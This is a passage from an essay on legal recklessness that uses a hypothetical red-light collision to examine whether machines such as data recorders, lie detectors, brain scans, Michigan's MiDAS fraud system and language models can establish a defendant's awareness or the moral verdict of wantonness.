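In the collision case, the readings are nearly enough to establish that a risk existed. A car driven over a pedestrian crossing at 68 mph against a red light can obviously kill someone. It has nearly three times the kinetic energy it would have at 40 mph, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

Whether the risk was substantial depends partly on its probability. Engineers might estimate, from traffic counts and the layout of the junction, that driving like this at that hour had a one in 500 chance of killing someone. The Code does not specify whether that is enough. It seems far too high a chance of killing a stranger, but it would be trivial if the only danger were a scratched bumper. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state code that follows the *Model Penal Code* on this point, concedes that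 nobody can define precisely which risks a defendant may not ignore.

The logs support a finding that the driver was aware of the risk, but they are not conclusive. At 68 mph a car covers about 100 feet per second, so if his speed was steady, the driver was about 320 feet away when the light turned red. If the yellow lasted four seconds, as it did in *Goldsmith*, he had a yellow or red signal ahead of him for about seven seconds and more than 700 feet, which almost no attentive driver would miss.

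But none of the readings shows that he was attentive. The recorder could show 68 mph and no braking if he was looking at his phone, dazzled by the sun, asleep or having a seizure. The law would treat these drivers differently. Under the Code, a convulsion is not a voluntary act, and a mistake about the traffic light is a defence if it left the driver unaware of the risk. But a driver who wrongly thought that the light was green could still have known that 68 mph was dangerous in a 40 mph zone, and one who knew that he was prone to seizures may have been reckless to drive at all.

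When the driver became aware of the danger also matters. On a dry road, a car at 68 mph needs roughly 370 feet to stop, allowing one and a half seconds for the driver to react. So once the light was red, even hard braking might not have kept him out of the junction. He may have made the blameworthy decision when the light turned yellow, or a mile earlier when he chose his speed, but the recorder keeps only the last seconds before a crash.

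Suppose the driver admits he knew he was doing something dangerous but says he never pictured a pedestrian. Some criminal law scholars think the Code's definition would have to be widened to cover him. A perfect record of his thoughts would not resolve the disagreement, which is about what the law should require him to have been thinking.

The readings do not show why he was in a hurry, so they cannot establish whether the risk was justified. They are strong evidence of a gross deviation, because few law-abiding people drive 28 mph over the limit through a light that has been red for three seconds. If no explanation emerged, most jurors would quickly conclude that his driving was a gross deviation. In many ordinary cases the evaluative judgment will be easy, and machines will have supplied most of the information jurors need to make it.

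### The same readings with a dying child in the car

Now suppose the driver was taking a dying child to hospital. As before, the car was travelling at 68 mph, the light had been red for 3.2 seconds, and he did not brake. He admits that he saw the light and knew he might hit someone, so his awareness is now clearer, but jurors could reasonably acquit him.

They could do so because the Code tells them to consider the purpose of the conduct. The Hawaii commentary quotes the Reporter, who led the drafting of the Code, as saying that a person may create even a substantial risk without being reckless if he "seeks to serve a proper purpose". His example was a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient, reasonably believing the patient has no safer chance.

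An acquittal would not be certain. Over five miles, driving at 68 mph instead of 40 saves about three minutes, which might decide whether the child lives. Slowing down for one crossing takes much less time than that. Jurors might therefore accept the speed and still condemn the failure to brake where people were likely to be walking. They might also ask whether an ambulance was nearby. If the driver had been racing a friend instead, the same readings could support a finding of extreme indifference.

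This example is weaker than it first appears, because the trip to the hospital is a historical fact that a phone's location history or a recorded emergency call might establish. A sceptic could reply that the original logs were merely incomplete, and that enough data would settle the verdict.

Suppose two jurors agree on every fact. Braking would have delayed the driver by half a minute and reduced his child's chance of survival by one percentage point. Driving on created a one in 500 chance of killing a pedestrian, and the driver knew roughly what both figures were. Driving on meant fewer expected deaths, since one in 100 is a greater chance than one in 500, and one juror acquits for that reason. The other convicts because she thinks a parent may not expose strangers on a crossing to a risk of death for the sake of his own child. They disagree about whether the risk was justified, and further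 algorithmic evidence could not settle that.

### Whether a state of mind is a fact

That argument treats awareness as a fact, like speed or the colour of the light. The best-known judicial support for this is a remark in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a civil fraud case in the English Court of Appeal. A company's directors invited the public to lend it money. Their prospectus said the loans would pay for altering the company's buildings, buying horses and vans, and developing the supply of fish, but they wanted the money to pay pressing debts. When a lender sued, the directors argued that they had only stated an intention, and that failing to carry it out did not make the statement false.

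Lord Justice Bowen rejected the argument, writing that the state of a man's mind "is as much a fact as the state of ...". He added that someone's state of mind at a particular time is very difficult to prove, but is a fact like any other if it can be established.

The judges found the directors' purpose much as jurors might find what the driver knew. They relied on what the directors admitted under cross-examination and on the circumstances, including £5,000 owed to the company's bankers and board meetings at which everyone had discussed its finances. Even so, they did not entirely agree about what the directors knew, though judges who differ on that can both believe there is a right answer. Lord Justice Fry concluded that the directors knew the statement was false. Bowen said only that they had made it so recklessly that it counted as fraud in law. "Recklessly" here meant not caring whether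 the statement was true, which differs from the Code's definition.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart challenged this kind of view in a 1949 essay, *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*. Duarte d'Almeida (2016) reconstructs the argument in *Geach and Ascriptivism*. Suppose we see Smith hit a woman, and we say "Smith hit her". We then learn that she stepped in his way while he was hammering a nail, or that she was about to attack him. We would withdraw the statement, or at least qualify it, even though nobody disputes how his arm moved. Hart inferred that we use "he did it" mainly to ascribe responsibility, that is, to hold Smith liable, rather than to describe what happened.

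Hart borrowed from property law the idea that such judgments are defeasible, meaning that they stand unless something defeats them, as a contract with all the usual ingredients stands unless there was, say, fraud. He denied that excuses all point to the absence of one psychological ingredient that every full action contains. If the same is true of recklessness, jurors who call the driver reckless are holding him responsible because no excuse has succeeded, not reporting something that was in his head.

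The philosopher Peter Geach replied to theories of this kind in 1960. Calling something bad may be a way of condemning it, but people also use the word without condemning anything. Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, gives the example "If gambling is bad, inviting people to gamble is bad", which someone can say without condemning either. The same point applies to the driver in an argument such as this:

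1. If the driver was reckless, his insurer will refuse to pay.
2. The driver was reckless.
3. Therefore his insurer will refuse to pay.

Someone who states only the first line has not blamed the driver. But the argument is valid only if "reckless" means the same thing in both lines, so the word's meaning cannot be the act of blaming.

Geach also distinguished blame from voluntariness with a story about a man who fell out of a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck. The dead man's brother demanded the culprit's life. The chief told the brother to climb the tree and fall on the culprit, and the brother declined. The brother thought the accident deserved death, but he could still tell it from a deliberate act. Geach concluded that calling an act voluntary describes how it was caused.

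Hart gave up his position. He left the essay out of a 1968 collection of his work, citing Geach's criticism and one other article. In a 1988 interview, he said it was a central mistake to claim that such statements ascribe rather than describe.

Duarte d'Almeida thinks Hart may have been right to retract the essay but did so for the wrong reason. Geach refuted an inference from what speakers do with a sentence to what it means. Hart's case did not really depend on that inference, because he relied on defeasibility, which Geach did not refute. Loui (1995) similarly reports in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* that even Hart's critics found defeasibility the most agreeable part of the paper.

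Geach's reply is enough to defend the view that awareness is a fact, but it does not show that recklessness as a whole is one. In his own example, "bad" also keeps its meaning in a sentence that begins with "if", and nobody would conclude from this that an instrument could detect badness. Hart's defeasibility fits some parts of recklessness better than others. The dying child can defeat the claim that the driver was reckless, but not the claim that he saw the red light.

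### A word that describes and evaluates at once

Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "courageous" thick concepts, a term that Bernard Williams made familiar in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). These words both describe and evaluate, whereas thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" describe little. "Reckless" in everyday speech is a thick concept, because calling someone reckless means that he took a risk and that he should not have taken it.

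Philosophers disagree about whether these two parts can be separated. R. M. Hare thought they could. On his kind of view, a person who saw nothing wrong with recklessness could still learn which acts other people call reckless and apply the word correctly. John McDowell doubted this in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), because the acts that a thick word covers may have nothing in common that someone could recognise without understanding the evaluation. An outsider could then memorise past examples but would not know how to apply the word to new cases.

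Trying to write a value-free definition of recklessness shows the force of McDowell's point. Suppose that a person is reckless if he knowingly takes more than a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone. This definition would condemn the surgeon, and it would excuse a teenager who drops bricks from a bridge onto a quiet road for fun, if the chance of hitting a driver were one in 5,000. Someone drafting the definition could add an exception for surgeons and a lower threshold for bricks, but would have to judge which risks are worth taking in order to choose them. Even if the final list matched most people's judgments, it would still be a record of evaluations that people had already made.

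The Code's definition separates awareness, which jurors can assess without approving or disapproving of anything, from the evaluation expressed by "unjustifiable" and "gross deviation". This weakens the most ambitious claim on McDowell's side, at least for law, because it shows that an important factual part can be detached from an everyday thick concept. Wantonness in the sense of extreme indifference is harder to divide, since "extreme indifference" both describes an attitude and condemns it.

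Lawyers could try to make the evaluative part more like a measurement. Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, examines this possibility for the reasonably prudent person test, which American courts use to decide whether someone was negligent in a civil case. He points out that legal standards are vague enough to have competing interpretations, some of which resemble rules. One identifies reasonable conduct with average conduct. Under another, named after the judge Learned Hand, it is unreasonable to skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Sheppard expects people who want to automate the law to favour formulaic interpretations such as averageness, even fringe ones, because they are cheaper to program.

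If "gross deviation" meant deviation from average driving, a computer could assess it by comparing the driver's speed with everyone else's. But this reading would excuse dangerous driving on any road where it was common, and the Code refers to a law-abiding person, not a typical one. In the agreed-facts example, the Hand formula would lead to the father's acquittal if it gave every life equal weight, but the second juror disputed that weighting. A legislature may adopt either formula, as legislatures did when they set blood-alcohol limits, but it would then be making the evaluative judgment itself, in advance and for everyone.

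### Where the line falls

What the driver saw and realised is a factual question, but whether his purpose justified the risk and whether ignoring it was a gross deviation are evaluative questions. Whether the risk was "substantial" is partly factual and partly evaluative, because the probability of a death is factual but someone has to decide how high a probability is too high.

The Code's wording complicates this division because it can be read as requiring the driver to have known that the risk was unjustifiable, as well as that it existed. The more sensible reading is that he must have known the facts that made the risk unjustifiable. Under the first reading, a driver who sincerely believed that being late for dinner justified driving at 68 mph would not be reckless, and people with worse values would have a better defence. The Code indirectly supports the second reading by providing that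 a defendant generally need not have known that his conduct was an offence.

English law divides dishonesty in a similar way. Since a 2017 UK Supreme Court decision, the fact-finder first establishes what the defendant actually knew or believed, and then decides whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The defendant need not have agreed with those standards.

Australia's federal Criminal Code, in a passage reproduced by the Attorney-General's Department, provides that the question whether taking a risk is unjustifiable "is one of fact". This probably means that the jury decides the question and not the judge, since lawyers often use the phrase in that sense. If so, the provision doesn't contradict the account of justification above, although it appears to. It establishes who decides whether the trip to the hospital justified the speed, without implying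 that anyone could measure the answer.

The division is awkward for Roth's suggestion about jurors, because awareness is both a historical fact and part of the recklessness question she would leave to them. If jurors may be relieved of deciding the colour of the light because an instrument can establish it more reliably, the same reasoning would justify relieving them of deciding what the driver knew, if some technology could reliably detect awareness.

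## Whether a machine can detect a state of mind

No device can yet show reliably what a person knew at a given moment in the past. Fact-finders infer it from other evidence, as the judges in *Edgington* inferred the directors' purpose from their debts and board meetings. Machines now supply much of that evidence. Inventors, researchers and at least one state agency have also tried to detect a person's knowledge directly by machine.

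### Inferring awareness from conduct and records

Jurors usually start from what most people in the defendant's position would have noticed. Most drivers see a signal straight ahead of them, so jurors who learn that the driver in the collision case had one in view for about seven seconds will probably infer that he saw it. Further records could strengthen or weaken that inference.

Suppose a camera in his car tracked his eyes and recorded him looking towards the signal two seconds before the crash. Suppose also that the event data recorder shows him easing off the accelerator for half a second as the light turned red, then pressing it again. The eye-tracking record is useful but not conclusive, because people can look straight at something without noticing it. The accelerator record is harder to explain if he never noticed the light.

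Likelihood ratios, used earlier for the red-light camera, can also express the weight of these records. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of drivers who notice a red light look towards it at that point, and so do 30% of those who don't notice it. The gaze log then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If 20% of the drivers who notice the light ease off the accelerator and speed up again, but only 1% of the others do, the accelerator record has a ratio of 20. Starting from even odds, the two records together give odds of 60 to 1 that he noticed the light, if they are independent. They may not be independent, because a driver who glances up and eases off at every junction out of habit could produce both records without taking in the colour. In that case, 60 to 1 would be far too high.

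Jurors rarely have data on how often drivers ease off as they approach a red light, so they rely on their own experience of driving. A car maker with recordings of millions of these approaches could estimate the rate more accurately, but it would still have to find out which of those drivers had noticed the light.

Messages and searches can show what someone was thinking about, though often not at the time of the act. If a driver who ran a red light had texted a friend five minutes earlier that he would run every light on the way, the message is strong evidence that he expected to take risks. A search that morning for the fine for running a red light is weaker evidence, because people look things up for many reasons. Phone records can support either side, since scrolling through messages suggests that he missed the light but not that he was unaware of any danger. Someone would also have to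 show that he, not a passenger, was holding the phone.

In all these examples, the machine records conduct, and a person infers awareness from it. Lie detectors and brain scanners are supposed to detect a state of mind more directly.

### Lie detectors in court

American law on scientific evidence began with a lie detector. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), James Frye, a murder defendant, wanted the jury to hear an expert on a "systolic blood pressure deception test", a forerunner of the polygraph. In theory, lying takes effort that telling the truth does not, and that effort raises blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that a scientific technique must have gained general acceptance in its field before an expert may testify based on it. The short opinion gave no figures for how often the test was right.

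In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, a military rule of evidence that barred all polygraph results. Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an informant on drug cases, gave a urine sample that tested positive for methamphetamine. An Air Force polygraph examiner reported no deception when Scheffer denied using drugs since joining the service. At his court-martial, Scheffer said that he had not knowingly taken the drug, so the outcome depended partly on his state of mind. The Supreme Court cited estimates of the polygraph's accuracy that ranged from about 87% in laboratory studies to little better than chance in the field.

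That range covers both useful and worthless evidence. If a polygraph is right about 87% of liars and 87% of truthful people, a truthful person is nearly seven times as likely as a liar to get a "no deception" result. If it is right about only 50% of each group, both are equally likely to get that result, so it is no evidence of truthfulness.

Four of the justices in *Scheffer* also justified the ban on the ground that judging credibility is the jury's duty and that a machine's opinion might lead jurors to give it up. The other five did not join that part of the opinion, so no majority held that a court could exclude a lie detector on this ground alone, however accurate it was.

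Even an accurate polygraph would give only indirect evidence of what someone once knew. It records bodily arousal while a person answers a question, so at best it tests whether he believes the answer now. If the driver in the collision case has persuaded himself in the months since that the light was green, he could sincerely say so and pass.

### Reading knowledge and recklessness from a brain scan

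Brain imaging might avoid the need to ask questions. In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) tested whether a computer could tell from a brain scan which of two *Model Penal Code* mental states, knowledge or recklessness, a person was in. Their 40 volunteers repeatedly decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked activity across their brains.

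On each trial, a volunteer saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held the contraband, and decided whether to carry one chosen at random. When there was only one suitcase, the volunteer knew that it held the contraband, and the researchers treated this as knowledge. When there were several, the chance that the chosen suitcase held the contraband was between 20% and 50%, which the researchers treated as recklessness. The volunteers also saw how likely a guard was to search them, from 0% to 80%. Half learned this before they saw the suitcases, and the other half learned it afterwards.

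The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the scans taken while the suitcases were on screen, using only trials in which the volunteer agreed to carry one. They tested the model on scans they had held back from the fitting. The table shows how often the model correctly classified those scans as knowledge or recklessness.

| Knowledge compared with | Search risk shown first | Suitcases shown first |
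|---|---|---|
| Two suitcases (50% risk) | 55.3% | 32.2% |
| Three suitcases (33% risk) | 79.6% | 35.3% |
| Four suitcases (25% risk) | 75.7% | 34.2% |
| Five suitcases (20% risk) | 71% | 32.1% |

For volunteers who learned the risk of a search before seeing the suitcases, the model did significantly better than chance except when the comparison was with a 50% risk. Vilares and colleagues suggest that the boundary between knowledge and recklessness may be blurred, or at least hard to detect, when the risk is high. For those who saw the suitcases first, the model failed completely, although the pictures were identical. Volunteers who learned the search risk first were also generally less willing to carry a suitcase.

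A success rate of 71% is impressive in an experiment but would be weak evidence at a trial. If the model were equally good at recognising both states, a result of "knowing" would be about 2.4 times as likely from someone who knew as from someone who was reckless. A juror who was 50% confident that the defendant knew would become 71% confident, which is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

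It is also uncertain what the model was detecting. The brain areas that indicated recklessness were mainly visual, and the reckless trials showed more suitcases on the screen. But seeing more objects cannot be the whole explanation, since the model failed for the group that saw the same pictures in the other order. Vilares and colleagues warn that the patterns they linked to knowledge might also appear when a person assesses a probability that has no legal importance. They add that knowledge and recklessness in law probably involve more than certainty and uncertainty. The task left some of this out. The researchers described the suitcase's contents as valuable items such as documents or microchips, avoiding the word "contraband", and volunteers did not have to decide whether a risk was justified.

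Legal scholars had debated whether the Code's line between knowledge and recklessness matches any real psychological difference. The study does better on this more modest question, and its results are some evidence that the line can match one. This supports the view that awareness is a fact about a person, though twenty people per group is a small sample.

### Why a later scan cannot recover an earlier thought

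The scanner measured the volunteers at the moment they learned the risk. The police would scan the driver weeks or months after the crash. They could ask him to remember the approach to the crossing or show him a reconstruction, but the scan would record him remembering or watching. He also now knows that a pedestrian was on the crossing, so a pattern that indicates certainty might reflect what he learned afterwards.

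A defendant would also have to cooperate. He could disrupt the test by counting backwards, moving his head or thinking about something else, which the volunteers in the experiment had no reason to do.

To decide whether the driver in the collision case was reckless or merely negligent, jurors also have to decide whether he was aware of the risk at all. The experiment didn't test that distinction. Vilares and colleagues compared awareness of a certainty with awareness of a possibility, and every volunteer could see how many suitcases there were, so they were all aware of the risk on every trial. A model trained only to sort scans into "knowing" and "reckless" will classify an unaware driver as one or the other.

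A recording made at the time would solve the problem of delay. If drivers wore headsets that monitor brain activity, or if cars tracked gaze and pupil size closely enough, investigators could examine data from the seconds before the crash. Researchers would still have to test the system on drivers approaching junctions, including some who had missed the light, to find out how often it was right.

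### A computer system that found fraud in Michigan

A government can act on a machine's finding about a state of mind without any technology of this kind. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency did so from 2013 with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) explains that the state came under severe financial pressure after the 2008 crisis. By 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and an auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private companies to build a system that would check eligibility and catch fraud.

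A claimant can be overpaid because an employer filed the wrong dates or a form was confusing, but fraud requires that the claimant meant to mislead. According to the plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS checked records for discrepancies, sent the claimant an online questionnaire, and automatically issued a finding of intentional misrepresentation if no answer came within ten days.

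The plaintiffs also alleged that MiDAS could create the discrepancy by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a calendar quarter. For example, a worker might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. She would truthfully report no earnings for those eight weeks, but averaging her $6,500 over 13 weeks would show her earning $500 in each of them.

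Grant Bauserman was one claimant who faced such a finding. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency sent him two notices, one stating that he had been ineligible and the other that he had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information from it. It demanded $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested on time through the agency's website, but no hearing took place, and in June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund. That September it reviewed the information he had submitted and declared both findings void, and it later returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, did not protest at first and was billed more than $8,000. He later said that the agency's messages had never reached him. If the allegations in *Cahoo* are right, the system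 would have counted a failure to respond like his as evidence of intent.

Carr reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022) also gives a figure of up to 40,000. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. Citing a 2017 report in the *Detroit Free Press*, Carr puts the error rate at 93%. This appears to be the share of fraud findings that the agency's later review found to be wrong, which is the measure that matters to someone accused of fraud. When claimants challenged the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them.

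The courts dealt with the lack of a hearing and did not rule on whether a machine may find intent. In *Cahoo*, a federal appeals court let the claimants' due-process case proceed in 2019, assuming for that purpose that their allegations were true. In the state case, the Michigan Supreme Court held that same year that the time limit for suing ran from when the agency first took someone's property. This limited the class to people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages from the state for the alleged due-process violation. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed damages, but thought the claimants did not meet it. The parties reached a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people,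 which a court approved in January 2024.

MiDAS is poor evidence about what a carefully built system could do. According to the plaintiffs, it did not test for intent but treated a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire as intent. The agency had in effect replaced a question about a person's mind with a mechanical test, much as legislatures did with blood alcohol. But no legislature had decided that a mismatch should be enough, and the agency still told Bauserman in its notice that he had lied.

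### How well people judge mental states

Human fact-finders are not a very high standard for a machine to beat. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues gave people across the United States short crime scenarios and asked which of the Code's mental states the main character was in. Vilares and colleagues report that the participants were quite good at recognising intentional, negligent and blameless conduct but confused knowledge with recklessness about 45% of the time. The distinction matters because, in some places, a killer who knew that an act would cause death may face the death penalty, while one who was only aware of a substantial risk would not.

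This figure and the brain-imaging model's 71% measure different skills, so comparing them doesn't show that the machine is better. Shen's participants read about fictional people and applied legal definitions to them, while the model sorted scans of real people into two categories that the researchers had fixed in advance. Jurors have a harder job than either, since they must first work out what the defendant was aware of and then apply the definition. Nobody knows how often jurors get the first part right, because a real trial has no known correct answer to check against.

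People also let the outcome influence what they think someone intended. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says that he does not care about its effect on the environment. His attitude is the same in both versions of the story, but most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally when the programme harms it, and that he did not help it intentionally when the programme helps. Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens Rea Ascription, Expertise and Outcome Effects*, found a similar pattern among professional judges, who were more inclined to call an outcome intentional when it was worse.

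Some philosophers reply that moral considerations are part of the ordinary meaning of "intentionally", so people who answer this way are using the word correctly. That may be true, but it does not help a legal test that is meant to establish what was in the defendant's mind. The driver in the collision case saw or missed the light before the car reached the crossing, and his awareness of it would have been the same if the pedestrian had jumped clear. Training as a judge does not seem to remove the tendency to let the outcome affect judgments of mental state, at least for intention, which is what Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde studied.

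### Language models and legal standards

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could in principle take in all the evidence and draw an inference from it, as jurors do. Researchers have begun to compare them with people on legal questions. Most of these tests measure whether the models answer consistently or as people do, not whether their answers are right.

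In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students given the same case had responded the same way, whereas the judges had been influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Changing GPT-4o's instructions did not make it decide more like a judge. The experiment shows what influences a decision, but it can't measure accuracy because the case has no correct answer.

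A later experiment did measure accuracy, on choice of law, the rules for deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. This is an advantage where rules determine the answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the models would judge recklessness, which calls for inference and evaluation.

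Other tests have focused on reasonableness, which is closer to that judgment. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used language models to repeat three published experiments on how laypeople judge negligence, consent and contracts. Each of about 10,000 simulated decisions came from a separate session with no memory of the others, so Arbel could assign versions of a scenario at random, as in an experiment with human subjects. In judging negligence, the models gave more weight to whether the conduct was socially normal than to whether its benefits exceeded its costs. People had done the same in the original study, contrary to what law textbooks teach. The models were better at reproducing which factors matter to people than how much each one matters. Arbel proposes them as a reference that judges could consult, much like a dictionary, and not as the final decision-maker.

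In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 26 models and 500 people, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take and how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the other half gave the amount they considered ideal. Patel and colleagues stated that they were comparing answers, not testing legal correctness. The models' answers usually fell within the human range, but the distributions of model and human answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions.

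The models' answers were much more uniform than people's. Most models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, whereas people's answers varied widely. The models also favoured the government more. The median person thought it could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the median answer from the models was 90 days. Overall, the models' answers resembled those of older, white, male and more educated participants more closely than those of other groups. So a model can match average opinion fairly well and still differ from it on questions about state power, which a criminal defendant has most reason to worry about.

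Agreement among models does not establish that they are accurate. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three models with three human annotators as graders of legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another far more than the humans did on how comprehensive the reasoning was (0.41 versus 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus. The paper concludes that the models' grades followed a shared pattern rather than human judgment. Disagreement among the humans may explain part of the weak correlation, though, because a consensus drawn from three people who hardly agree is not very meaningful.

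A model that agrees with people may also repeat their mistakes. Psychologists have found that people who are angry about something unrelated blame a careless person more and want a harsher punishment. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested for this in language models, using short accounts of negligence such as a drunk driver injuring someone. When researchers steered the models towards anger and let them reason before answering, their ratings of blame and punishment tended to rise, as people's do. Without the reasoning step, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. Either result would be undesirable in a juror, and the second is harder to anticipate.

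None of these experiments tested whether a model could correctly determine what a real person had been aware of. Such a test would need cases in which somebody already knows the truth.

### What a system learns from verdicts

Developers who wanted to build a recklessness detector would probably turn to past cases. They could collect the evidence from thousands of trials, label each defendant according to the verdict, and train a system to predict the label. But a verdict records what fact-finders decided, which may differ from what the defendant was thinking.

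Suppose 1,000 drivers claim they never noticed a red light, but 600 of them did. The fact-finders disbelieve 90% of the 600 who noticed it and wrongly disbelieve 30% of the 400 who did not.

| | Fact-finder decides the driver noticed | Fact-finder decides the driver did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Driver noticed (600) | 540 | 60 |
| Driver did not notice (400) | 120 | 280 |

A system that reproduced every one of these decisions would score 100% against the fact-finders, but 82% of its 1,000 findings would match what the drivers had actually seen. Of its 660 findings that a driver had noticed the light, 120 would be false. Its developers could truthfully advertise perfect accuracy at predicting decisions, and they would have no way to discover the 82% figure.

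More data would not remove these errors if fact-finders make them systematically. Research on intention suggests that fact-finders might be more likely to find awareness when the victim dies. If they are, the system will learn to treat a death as evidence of what the driver saw. It will apply that rule more consistently than any jury, with no sign that anything is wrong. If Michigan had trained a successor to MiDAS on the system's findings from 2013 to 2015, a large majority of the fraud labels would have been false.

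Verdicts also combine questions that a detector of awareness would have to separate. Jurors give no reasons for a general verdict, so an acquittal for reckless homicide might mean that they doubted the driver saw the light, that they thought a dying child in the back seat justified the risk, or that they felt sorry for him. A system trained on these verdicts would learn a mixture of factual findings, value judgments and mercy. Guilty pleas distort the data further, because a defendant may admit recklessness to avoid a more serious charge, whatever he was aware of at the time.

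Posner objects that models trained on written judgments, which seem more informative because they give reasons, learn the "official story" of the law, in which judges present their decisions as following from the rules. He says the models have no access to what actually moved the judges. When a judge writes that the defendant "must have known" the light was red, the judge may be drawing an honest inference from the evidence, or may be using the phrase because a conviction requires it. Posner adds that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer either.

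Unlike the likelihood ratio from DNA software that Roth discusses, the question of whether the driver noticed the light has a true answer. But in an ordinary case, only the driver ever had direct access to that answer, and he may have forgotten it or have reason to lie.

The best way around the difficulty is to collect labels that do not come from courts. Researchers could put people in a driving simulator, stop it without warning just after a light turns red, and ask what colour the light was. These drivers would have little reason to lie and little time to forget. With enough drivers, a system could learn which patterns of gaze, steering and pedal use accompany noticing a light. Researchers could then measure its errors on new drivers, much as technicians test an Alcotest on solutions of known strength. The results might not carry over fully to real roads, where people are tired, frightened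 or late. But a system tested this way could give jurors a measured error rate for the narrow question of whether a driver noticed a signal, which neither a lie detector nor a record of past verdicts can do.

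## Relying on a machine for a measurement and for a moral verdict

If researchers could measure how often a device correctly detects that a driver noticed a red light, jurors could rely on it much as they rely on a signal log. A hypothetical program could take in all the evidence in the collision case and output one word, "wanton". Even if this verdict were true and the program were usually right, many people would still think a juror should not adopt the verdict solely because the program gave it, although they would not mind her trusting the log about the colour of the light.

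Philosophers call this problem moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because another source holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. Most of the debate is about people trusting each other. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) begins with someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. She may take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, and she may weigh the friend's arguments, but it seems odd for her to accept that eating meat is wrong just because the friend told her so. Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". The puzzle is why anyone should refuse it if accepting it would give them knowledge.

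"Wanton" partly describes and partly evaluates, so a juror could rely on the program for the descriptive part without deferring to it on the moral question. But jurors might already know what the driver did, saw and felt, and be unsure only whether his indifference to other people's safety was bad enough to count as wanton. In that case, the program's one-word answer is pure moral testimony.

### Knowing that he was wanton without knowing why

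Hills proposed the best-known explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She argued that adults have strong reasons to seek moral understanding and not only true moral beliefs. Her later article breaks this understanding down into abilities. A juror who understands why the driver was wanton can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why he was wanton;
- explain it in her own words;
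- conclude that he was wanton from the facts that made him so;
- pick out those facts if someone tells her only that he was wanton;
- reach the right conclusion about a similar driver from the facts of that case;
- explain the conclusion about that driver too.

A juror who has only the program's output may have none of these abilities. If another juror asked her whether the driver would still have been wanton had he sounded his horn all the way to the crossing, she could only run the program again.

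According to Hills, understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases and lets them act for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He means well and does the right thing, but he doesn't act for the reasons that make it right, so his action lacks what philosophers call moral worth.

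Being able to judge new cases matters less to a juror, who usually decides only one. It still matters somewhat during deliberations, because a juror who cannot explain the verdict cannot tell whether a new argument should change her vote. Moral worth concerns how much credit the juror deserves, but the driver, who may go to prison, has more reason to care whether the verdict is right. Hills's account therefore better explains why the juror falls short of an ideal than why a court should object.

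Hills thinks that a person with poor moral judgment may do better to follow someone else's than to work out moral questions alone. Similarly, someone who cannot stop after one glass of wine should not try to copy a temperate person who can. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves out first-hand experience. A juror who was once nearly hit on a crossing might understand something about the driver's indifference that she can't put into words.

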